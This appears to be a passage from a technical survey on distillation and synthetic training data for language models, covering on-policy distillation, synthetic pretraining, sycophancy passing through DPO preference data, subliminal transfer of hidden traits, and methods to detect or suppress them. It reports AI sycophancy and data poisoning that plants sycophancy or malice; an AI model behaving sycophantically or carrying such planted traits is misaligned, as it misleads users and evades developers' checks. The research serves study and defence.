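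Distillation can work poorly because the teacher is too much more capable than the student, a problem researchers call the "capacity gap". *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the benefit of distillation rose with the teacher's ability up to a point and then declined. Long reasoning seems to make the problem worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small students can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces, which may be too complex for them.

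DeepSeek's 1.5B student shows that long traces can still help a small model a great deal, though DeepSeek didn't compare them with shorter ones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions how much it matters, because common evaluations may not reflect how developers use the models. Instead of relying on a general rule, a developer can generate a few thousand examples with each candidate teacher and train a trial student on each set.

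### On-policy distillation

A student trained on a teacher's text learns only to continue text the teacher would write, but in use it has to continue its own. For example, the student may get a sign wrong in the third line of a calculation. If the teacher rarely makes that mistake, the training data contains few examples of how to continue after it, and the error may lead to others.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers during training, and the teacher calculates how likely each token was, given the text before it. Training then raises the student's probability for a token if the teacher's was higher, and lowers it if the teacher's was lower. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of its own text, including its mistakes, whereas a program that checks only the final answer produces one result for the whole attempt.

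*Nemotron 3 Ultra* states the objective for several teachers at once:

J(θ) = Σᵢ λᵢ E [ Σₜ ( log πᵢ(yₜ|sₜ) − log π_θ(yₜ|sₜ) ) ]

- θ stands for the student's weights, which training adjusts to make J as large as possible.
- i identifies a domain, such as software repair, and λᵢ is the weight given to that domain.
- E is the average over prompts from the domain and over answers that the student writes to them.
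- yₜ is the token at position t in the answer, and sₜ is the prompt plus all the student's earlier tokens.
- πᵢ(yₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the domain's teacher gives the token, and π_θ(yₜ|sₜ) is the student's own probability for it.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the term in the inner brackets is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training discourages the token. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the term is about +1.1. J is at most zero, and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every point in the text the student might generate.

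NVIDIA used this method to combine specialists rather than to shrink a model. Its developers trained more than ten teachers for subjects such as web search and software repair, then distilled them into one large student. They had tried reinforcement learning on all the subjects together, but each batch then contained few examples of any one subject. The table compares scores before distillation, after two rounds of it, and for the specialist teachers:

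| Test | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| OmniScience (not inventing facts) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student recovered most of the teacher's advantage in software repair and in avoiding invented facts, and surpassed its teacher at command-line work. It gained very little on Humanity's Last Exam. The developers' explanation is that the teacher for this subject had learned new ways of reasoning from examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the student rarely wrote anything similar, so the teacher had little of that reasoning to reward.

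The developers partly addressed this problem by first fine-tuning the student briefly on examples like those used to train the teachers. Without this warm-up, the BrowseComp score was 33.0 instead of 44.4. They don't give a score for the warm-up alone, so some of the difference may come directly from the extra examples. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made almost no difference.

The developers also tried training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student wrote. This should supply more information, but it did worse on some agent tasks. They suspect the teacher's probabilities become unreliable after text the teacher would never have written.

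### On-policy distillation with small students

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the developers of several large models, including DeepSeek and GLM-5, have adopted on-policy distillation. Results with very small students are mixed. In *SOD* (2026), replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the average accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter student. A variant that reweights the teacher's feedback at each step did better with the larger teacher.

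*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the best teacher depends on the student's size. A 0.6B model got its most useful guidance from a copy of itself that had a correct solution in its prompt. For a 1.7B model answering yes-or-no questions, a separate 8B teacher was better.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examines a failure that ordinary accuracy scores would hide. The researchers distilled Qwen3-8B into three smaller Qwen3 models using 13,597 mathematics problems. In one version, the models answered directly. In the other, they wrote long reasoning first, after a short round of fine-tuning on other solutions to learn the format. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

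| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after | Long reasoning, before | Long reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B student | 42.7% | 54.9% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| 1.7B student | 29.4% | 44.0% | 35.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.6B student | 4.8% | 32.8% | 23.8% | 29.4% |
| 8B teacher | – | 59.5% | – | 85.7% |

Every student improved, but part of the 0.6B model's large gain with direct answers came from learning to mark its final answer clearly. The two smaller students gained little with long reasoning and ended up less accurate than with direct answers.

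The students' main problem was that they stopped ending their reasoning. After about five training steps, the share of the 0.6B student's responses that ended their reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. A special token marks the end of the reasoning, and the teacher scores it like any other. When a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave that token a high probability. But in a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave it a probability above about one in ten million, so the student received almost no signal that it should have stopped earlier.

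Training mostly preserved the stops that came with correct answers and removed the others. Before distillation, 52% of the 4B student's stops came with a correct answer, but only 4% of the 0.6B student's did, so the smaller model had very few stops left after training. Some of its unfinished responses had already reached the solution. The correct number appeared in 24% of those the researchers could check, compared with 4% expected by chance.

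The experiment covers only mathematics and one family of models. After distillation, a student's average accuracy on a single attempt never exceeded the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. This fits NVIDIA's experience with Humanity's Last Exam. On-policy distillation makes a student more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve, but helps much less with problems it never solves.

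### Training from scratch on generated text

All these students began with ordinary pre-training. *It's All Training* instead describes small models that the French company Pleias and several universities trained only on synthetic text. The dataset, SYNTH, contains nearly 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other pages, mostly recipes. Most of the articles come from a list of those that Wikipedia's volunteers consider especially important.

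To make SYNTH, the developers first sent about 81,000 requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for sample questions, answers and reasoning. They then fine-tuned smaller models, mainly Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on these samples and used the fine-tuned models to generate the dataset.

For each passage, a model writes about 100 questions. Randomly chosen settings control the difficulty, the style and the kind of user, because asking one large model with varied instructions had produced questions that were too similar. A second model receives the question, its source passage and a related passage, and writes brief reasoning and an answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, since a model trained only on confident answers may learn to answer everything. Other parts of the dataset cover arithmetic, creative writing, editing, and answering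 from supplied documents.

The developers trained models with 56 million, 321 million and 594 million parameters, and a larger one that uses about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token. None received separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, since the training text already contained instructions, answers and reasoning.

To isolate the effect of the data, the developers trained two more models with the same design as the 594-million-parameter one, using Wikipedia text (FineWiki) and educational PDFs from the web (FinePDFs-Edu). Neither could answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format, so both received conventional fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples.

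| Training data | Separate fine-tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | No | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| FineWiki | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |

Models trained on SYNTH outscored the web-trained models by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The multiple-choice lead is harder to interpret because random guessing among four options gives 25%, and the web-trained models had barely learned to do the task. The open-ended tests are better evidence that training on SYNTH gave models more usable knowledge and skill, though each result comes from a single training run.

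The comparison also used equal computing power for training but left out the computing power used to generate SYNTH. Including its share of that, the SYNTH model took 2,379 GPU-hours, compared with about 945 and 1,019 for the others. The SYNTH figure excludes the Gemini requests. Each model's share shrinks as more models train on the same dataset.

The SYNTH models scored within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a conventional model of similar size, on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, after training on at least 80 times fewer tokens. But Gemma and Gemini generated those tokens, and the comparison leaves out the vast amounts of text used to train those two models.

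The models did worse on tests of broad knowledge of the kind found on the web. The developers measured this limit by asking the largest model about 500 subjects from the seed articles and 600 other Wikipedia subjects. It declined to answer for 20% of the seed subjects and 67% of the others. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims about the seed subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the others. On the non-seed subjects, OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about the same number of parameters per token, declined only 7% of the time, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

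Declining to answer is better than inventing facts, and the questions that called for uncertainty probably helped teach the model to decline. The knowledge it lacks has to be added to the training data. For telecommunications, the developers generated 460 million tokens from Wikipedia articles and technical standards on the subject. Fine-tuning the 594-million-parameter model on this text raised its score on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%.

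## Traits that pass from the generating model to the trained model

Developers choose a teacher model for its abilities, but the student model can also pick up unintended habits. Some are easy to spot in the training data, such as the confident style that early models trained to imitate ChatGPT acquired. Others pass through data that looks harmless when a person reads the examples one at a time.

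### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) measured one form of it, abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU that all 49 models in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 different messages, from "Are you sure?" to "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." A model's sycophancy rate is the share of these challenges after which it switched to a wrong answer.

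For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged at 33%.

Most of the increase came from one part of the preference data. OLMo 3's developers had built 125,000 pairs by delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. They built another 125,000 pairs using answers from 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO with only the delta-learning pairs, the rate reached 38%, compared with 21% when they used only the judged pairs.

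Nothing in the data obviously trains a model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples are multi-turn conversations, and a search of these found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both answers complied with the user's request and differed only in quality. A judge model labeled 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as endorsing the user's opinion. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. A reader of these pairs would expect training on them to make a model less sycophantic.

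### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

The DPO objective suggests an explanation. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen answer and teacher R every rejected one, with probabilities p_C(y) and p_R(y) of producing an answer y. If y and y′ are the two answers in a pair, the odds that y is the chosen one are

[ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ] ÷ [ p_C(y′) / p_R(y′) ]

In the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, the logarithm of these odds equals r(y) − r(y′), the difference in reward. The reward that best explains the labels is therefore

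r(y) = ln [ p_C(y) / p_R(y) ]

DPO thus rewards whatever C writes more often than R, whether or not it improves the answer. Blank and colleagues replaced the two probabilities with the teachers' measured sycophancy rates, s_C and s_R, to get the predictor ln(s_C/s_R). This is an approximation, because the rates come from arguments over quiz answers, which hardly appear in the data. The student therefore has to generalise from other differences between the teachers.

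To test the predictor, the team regenerated the answers with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They trained OLMo 3's SFT model on data from 15 teacher pairs, each from a single family. The table shows some of the results, with each teacher's sycophancy rate in brackets. The student's rate was 12.5% before this training.

| Teacher for chosen answers | Teacher for rejected answers | ln(s_C/s_R) | Student's rate |
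|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

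The predictor explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A teacher's own rate predicted its student's rate less well. Qwen3-4B switched after 7% of challenges, but the student that learned to prefer its answers switched after 28%. Llama 3.1 8B switched after 45%, and its student after 14%. There were exceptions to the fit, such as Llama 3.2's 3B and 1B models, which have nearly equal rates, but preferring the 3B model's answers raised the student's rate to 22%.

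In the last row of the table, reversing the labels of the original Qwen pairs cut the student's rate from 38% (35% in the paper's main text) to 0.6%, well below where it started. This is strong evidence that the direction of the preference causes the change, but it isn't a usable remedy because the student's accuracy on the full MMLU test fell from 57.7% to 39.3%. The drop was partly because the student copied the small teacher's wordiness and often ran out of space before giving an answer.

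SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other training methods that contrast good answers with bad ones raised it to between 32% and 45%. The effect also appeared in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, had lowered its rate from 11% to 7%. When the researchers replaced the answers in that data with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

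### Why filtering failed

If a few bad examples caused the sycophancy, a developer could find and delete them. Blank and colleagues tried this using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They measured how DPO had changed these activations in conversations where a user challenged an answer, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched that change. Deleting the top 60,000 pairs had almost no effect on the sycophancy, although in earlier work on another unwanted behaviour, deleting the top 30,000 had removed 63% of it.

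A second method selected the 25,000 pairs most favoured by a system prompt describing a submissive assistant. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy less than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did. The number of pairs mattered much more. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs produced sycophancy rates of 14%, 27% and 31%. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a developer could discard over 70% of the preference dataset and still get the same sycophantic model.

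The finding is limited because all 11 challenges left the correct answer open. The researchers also tried six messages that named a particular wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The model switched its answer in response to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. DPO therefore made the model more sensitive to vague pressure, but the model already had almost no resistance to specific suggestions.

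This also makes a low rate hard to interpret. Qwen3-0.6B almost never switched after a vague challenge, but switched 59% of the time when the user named a wrong answer. It may repeat itself unless the user supplies another answer. If so, the student may have learned from Qwen3-32B's answers to respond more closely to what the user has just written, which is usually a good habit. The study didn't test this explanation.

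### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass through data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Their work used both open models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which is no longer available. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with open models:

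1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of random numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and 10,000 examples remain.
3. A student, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the system prompt, trains on these lists.
4. A control student trains on lists from a teacher with no such prompt.
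5. The researchers ask both students for their favourite animal.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the first student named the teacher's animal more often than the control did for several of the ten animals, including pandas and eagles, but less often for elephants, dogs and tigers. The strongest effects involved politicians. The student of a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

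The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. One-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because one-digit numbers leave less room for a hidden signal.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's lists from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. Cloud and colleagues had found similar transfer through computer code and written reasoning, and with a misaligned teacher as well as an animal-loving one.

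They also proved a theorem about why this can happen. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The theorem holds whatever that output contains, but it doesn't guarantee a movement large enough to change what the student says.

### An artefact or a general mechanism?

The main dispute in 2026 concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that most of these experiments used. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

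W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are much smaller matrices, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the LoRA rank in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training on data from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank that produced the most transfer differed between animals, and full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

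The effect also depended on the system prompt. When a student was trained and tested with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers. When the test used Qwen's usual prompt instead, the figure was about 1%. Most of the learned change acted at tokens that appeared in both training and testing, such as the name "Qwen" in the system prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

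Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, asked what the student learns. They compared the teacher's activations with and without the trait prompt and averaged the difference over many inputs:

v = average of [ h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here h is the model's internal state and x is a request for numbers. Steering a model by adding the vector v to its activations can make it behave as if it had received the trait prompt. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, hardly any of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of its new preference.

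This account helps explain why only some traits transfer. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on its stated preferences, and none of these preferences passed to a student. The account also explains why the teacher and student usually need to share a base model. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, so a vector that accounts for one model's numbers doesn't help predict another's.

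The two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the LoRA update was enough to reproduce most of the effect at ranks below 64. The steering vector describes what passes to the student, and the LoRA results show the conditions under which the transfer is strong enough to notice.

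In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report results that cast doubt on the claim that LoRA is the cause. They trained only the embedding matrix, which converts each token into a vector, without LoRA on the other layers. Transfer became stronger, and it appeared even in Llama 3 models that had shown very little under the standard method. Limited updates may therefore favour subliminal learning whether or not they are low-rank. Full fine-tuning may give the student other ways to fit the numbers, though nobody has shown this directly.

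Hu and colleagues also recovered the trait from the numbers in cases where the student hadn't learned it. This suggests that the teacher's output reliably carries the signal and that the student's training method determines whether the signal has any effect. If so, a failed transfer doesn't show that the data is free of the signal.

Other results conflict more directly. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 8B, while Blank, Bhatia and colleagues did find some. The teams used different training settings, which may explain the difference because the effect is so sensitive. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found that subliminal learning in language models requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Plain gradient descent didn't work in their experiments, but it had worked for Cloud and colleagues in small networks, and another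 group has reported success with it in language models.

### Transfer to neighbouring traits

Most studies test only whether the student acquires the teacher's exact preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instead measured how each teacher's data changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. They tested colours, animals and cities in 30 combinations of model, data type and training method.

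In 75% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". The answer that gained most wasn't always closely related to the trait, but in 56% of cases an answer from the same group, such as the same family of colours, gained more than the trait did. Gains are measured relative to the original model, so an answer may gain a lot and still be unlikely. The results fit the steering account well, since similar ideas tend to have similar directions. A test for one exact trait can therefore miss a broader change.

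### Traits in a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's traits can pass to a student through reinforcement learning, where the student trains on its own text. They had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge with a preference for one animal scored the lists, and the student never saw the judge's text. They compared each student with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

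The student's preference moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The changes were tiny, typically altering the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Where the researchers sampled answers, these often hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The judge's score was also the probability that it would have written the list itself, whereas LLM judges in alignment pipelines usually write a grade or a verdict, which may carry much less of this signal. Kim and Choi nevertheless found that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass these dispositions on to their students.

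### Judges that favour related students

A judge model can also reward traits that a student picked up from training data generated by a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much more a judge favours such a student. The average leakage score was 8.9% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash generated the data and the larger models GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. It was 19.3% when the generator had been fine-tuned so that it inherited from the judge. Some of the preference remained even when the generator and the student had trained on different instructions.

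These are older models, and the size of the effect may have changed. The problem still matters when comparing datasets with an LLM judge, because a teacher from the judge's family can appear to produce better students than it does.

Taking the judge from another model family has little downside, but doing the same for the teacher may lower the student's performance. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a study of synthetic data in several languages, recommends choosing a teacher from the student's family because this substantially improved performance. However, subliminal learning also works best when the teacher and student share a base model.

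### Models that share teachers

A few models now generate training data for many others. Qwen models generated preference data for OLMo 3 and reasoning traces for OpenThoughts, while DeepSeek and GLM models supplied much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's data. If trained models inherit traits from the models that generated their data, models from separate developers could become more alike. Using one model to check another would then catch fewer mistakes.

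The sycophancy study provides a small measurement of this. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have different base models, and their developers used different preference data. After DPO, the sycophancy rate was 32% for OLMo 3 and 7% for Tülu 3. When the researchers trained Tülu 3 on OLMo 3's preference data instead, its rate rose to 29%, which removed nearly all of the difference between the two models on this one trait.

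It is harder to say how much shared teachers contribute to similarity in general. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) notes that students can inherit and even amplify a teacher's lack of variety, but it attributes the similarity between models' outputs to their base models. Developers pre-train these on much of the same web text, so some similarity would exist even without synthetic data. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train several base models on data from one teacher, and one base model on data from several teachers, then compare the results.

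### Finding and suppressing a hidden trait

If reading the examples doesn't reveal a trait, a developer can look for it in the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best helps a model predict the data. In theory, no prompt can do this better than the one the teacher received. SALVE first learns a prompt made of numbers rather than words, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that improve its predictions. In 18 of 20 attempts on lists of numbers, the recovered prompt named the teacher's animal.

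SALVE also worked on real preference data. The researchers started with 740,000 pairs from Tülu 2.5's preference data and selected 25,000 that would encourage sycophancy or malice but looked unrelated to either. This hidden effect passed between model families, and SALVE could still detect it. Someone could plant such a trait deliberately, a risk covered in a later section. The researchers haven't yet shown that SALVE can find a trait that arose by accident, and a single prompt may describe only the dataset's most prominent effect.

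Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, looked at the student's weights instead. One teacher generates datasets for several unrelated tasks, and a copy of the student trains on each. The skills learned differ from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The method, STIFLE, divides the average change by its variation to find the most consistent direction:

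u ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average weight change, and S measures how the changes vary between datasets. Subtracting the right amount of this direction removed the animal preference with little loss of skill. Subtracting several times that amount made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer discover a trait without knowing what to look for. However, STIFLE returns a direction whether or not a trait exists. The team tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also identifies inherited traits from the student's LoRA update, without access to the training data.

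A developer can also try to prevent the transfer during training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty that keeps the student's token probabilities close to the original model's. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The table shows average results for five models that learned to solve school mathematics problems from an animal-loving teacher:

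| Training | Change in probability of naming the animal | Gain in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +3.3 points | +23.0 points |
| With early penalty | +0.9 points | +22.2 points |

The penalty removed about three-quarters of the unwanted change with little average loss of performance, and developers can use it without knowing what the trait is. For Llama 3 8B, though, the gain in mathematics was 7.3 points smaller. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, as did paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. DPO already penalizes moving away from the starting model, but OLMo 3 still became more sycophantic, so a similar penalty may not be enough for preference data.

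### What a developer can check

Reviewers who read individual examples can find wrong facts, unjustified refusals, copied instructions and open flattery, but they will miss a small difference in habits that becomes significant only across 100,000 pairs, because no single pair contains an error. Better filters will miss it too if they judge one example at a time.

Some evidence supports using varied teachers. The judged pairs from 23 models raised OLMo 3's sycophancy rate by about 9 points, compared with 26 for the delta-learning pairs. Some risk remains because judges tend to choose answers from more capable models, which are often more sycophantic. Using a teacher from another model family should prevent most subliminal learning, but it didn't stop sycophancy from passing from Qwen to OLMo.

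Developers can also measure traits in candidate teachers before generating any data. Testing the models on a few thousand questions would have shown that Qwen3-32B was over 20 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. Pairing models with similar rates of a trait limits its transfer, but such models may also be similar in quality, and delta learning works less well when the quality gap is small. Testing teachers beforehand covers only the traits that developers think to measure.

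Testing the student's behaviour after each stage catches some problems that the earlier checks miss, and it shows which stage to repair. Testing only the finished OLMo 3 would have shown that the model was sycophantic without linking the problem to DPO. The choice of test questions matters as much as the timing. If the researchers had used only the challenges that named a wrong answer, they would have seen no increase in sycophancy after DPO. A preference for wolves can also disappear when the system prompt changes, so a developer needs to test with both the training prompt and the prompts users will encounter.

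## What an open pipeline contains and what it makes possible

Most of these checks need the training data, the names of the models that generated it, and copies of the student from several stages. A developer who publishes only the finished model gives outsiders none of them. An alignment pipeline has many parts that a developer could publish:

- Seeds and generating prompts show which subjects the developers tried to cover.
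- Generator, reward and judge models let others produce more data, or test for traits that a student may have inherited. If a developer can't share a model, its exact name and version still help.
- Filters and their thresholds show what the developers threw away.
- The finished data lets others train on the same examples and search them for errors.
- Training code and settings let others repeat the training.
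- Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared.

### What each project released

In 2024, NVIDIA announced it was open-sourcing the pipeline behind Nemotron-4 340B's alignment data. The claim was mostly fair if "pipeline" means the method, since outsiders could run the published prompts on the final model and might get better data. But NVIDIA's list of releases doesn't include the intermediate Nemotron models that replaced Mixtral as generators, or the roughly 1.4 million synthetic examples.

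NVIDIA has since released much more data. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the white paper introducing the model family, promised weights, software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights". That condition matters because NVIDIA gets some of its data from vendors. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the paper on the largest model, lists the base and final models, a compressed version, the reward model, new pre-training data, a post-training collection, recipes and reinforcement learning environments. The list doesn't include the specialist teachers that NVIDIA distilled into the model.

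Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, followed in August 2026. In its model card, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was releasing its final pre-training and post-training data. Anyone can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual data, but NVIDIA must approve access to the rest. The card names the generators of dozens of synthetic datasets, but lists the generators of several reinforcement learning datasets only as "Undisclosed".

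The most complete release is the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which includes the data and checkpoints from every stage, training logs, and the code for processing data, training and evaluation. The team also released the larger pools from which it selected the data, including 9 trillion tokens for pre-training, so that others can test different selections. Teams with less computing power can use a sample of 150 billion tokens.

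*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training recipe from Amazon that depends on what others have released openly. All 9 million of its fine-tuning examples come from 17 public datasets. The paper lists the terms of each dataset, the models that generated the answers for most of them, and the settings for all eight training stages. Its abstract and conclusion do not announce a release of the trained model or the assembled reinforcement learning prompts, so a team following the recipe may have to rebuild those prompts from the description.

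| Project | Models | Data | Method and code | Restricted or not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Final model, reward model | 10,000 human-annotated examples | Generating prompts, training code | Synthetic examples, intermediate generators |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Base, final and compressed models, reward model | New pre-training sets, post-training collection | Recipes, training environments | Specialist teachers |
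| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (2026) | Final model | Final pre-training and post-training data | Recipes, names of many generators | Some generators' names; part of the data needs approval |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Every stage, with intermediate checkpoints | Every stage, with the source pools | Code for data, training and evaluation; logs | Closed models used as judges |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | None announced | 17 existing public datasets | Settings and reward design for each stage | Trained model, assembled prompts |

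### A pipeline as general software

The prompts that NVIDIA published in 2024 suited one project. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for generating synthetic data, which NVIDIA offers free under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Users supply their own access to language models.

A user describes the dataset as a table and defines each column. Some columns hold values drawn at random in chosen proportions, others hold a model's responses to a prompt, and others hold checks or scores of the results. A prompt can refer to other columns, and the program uses these references to work out which columns to generate first.

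To recreate the plum jam dialogue, for example, a user might define one column for the topic, another for the cook's experience and a third for a question that a model writes from both. Further columns would hold the answer, a count of its paragraphs and a judge's score. The user would generate a few rows, read them and revise the definitions before running the specification at full scale. Because the specification states the intended mix of topics, the user can compare it with the rows that pass the filters and see whether the filters have removed the difficult topics.

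The specification refers to models by role, such as writer or judge, so a user can replace a paid service with a model on their own machines without rewriting any prompts. When a user publishes a dataset through the tool, the tool includes the specification as a file that others can load, edit and run.

Greco and colleagues report how much a strict pipeline discards. NVIDIA generated 300,000 candidate examples of turning plain requests into database queries and kept 96,500 after syntax checks and scoring by five judges. For search agents, 50,000 chains of facts became 24,000 questions but only about 7,000 valid trajectories. Small datasets can still be effective when a program can check every example. Training on 9,949 examples of JSON, a format software uses to exchange data, raised a small Nemotron model's accuracy on one test of JSON output from 80.2% to 86.9%.

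The tool can enforce only the checks that a user adds, so a carefully specified jam dataset could still give the wrong setting temperature in every row.

### Later models trained on Nemotron data

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example of reuse, a 16-billion-parameter Italian model that the company Engineering Group trained from scratch. Synthetic examples from Nemotron made up 13% of the tokens in the second stage of pre-training and 41% in the third, or about 14% of the 2.5 trillion tokens overall.

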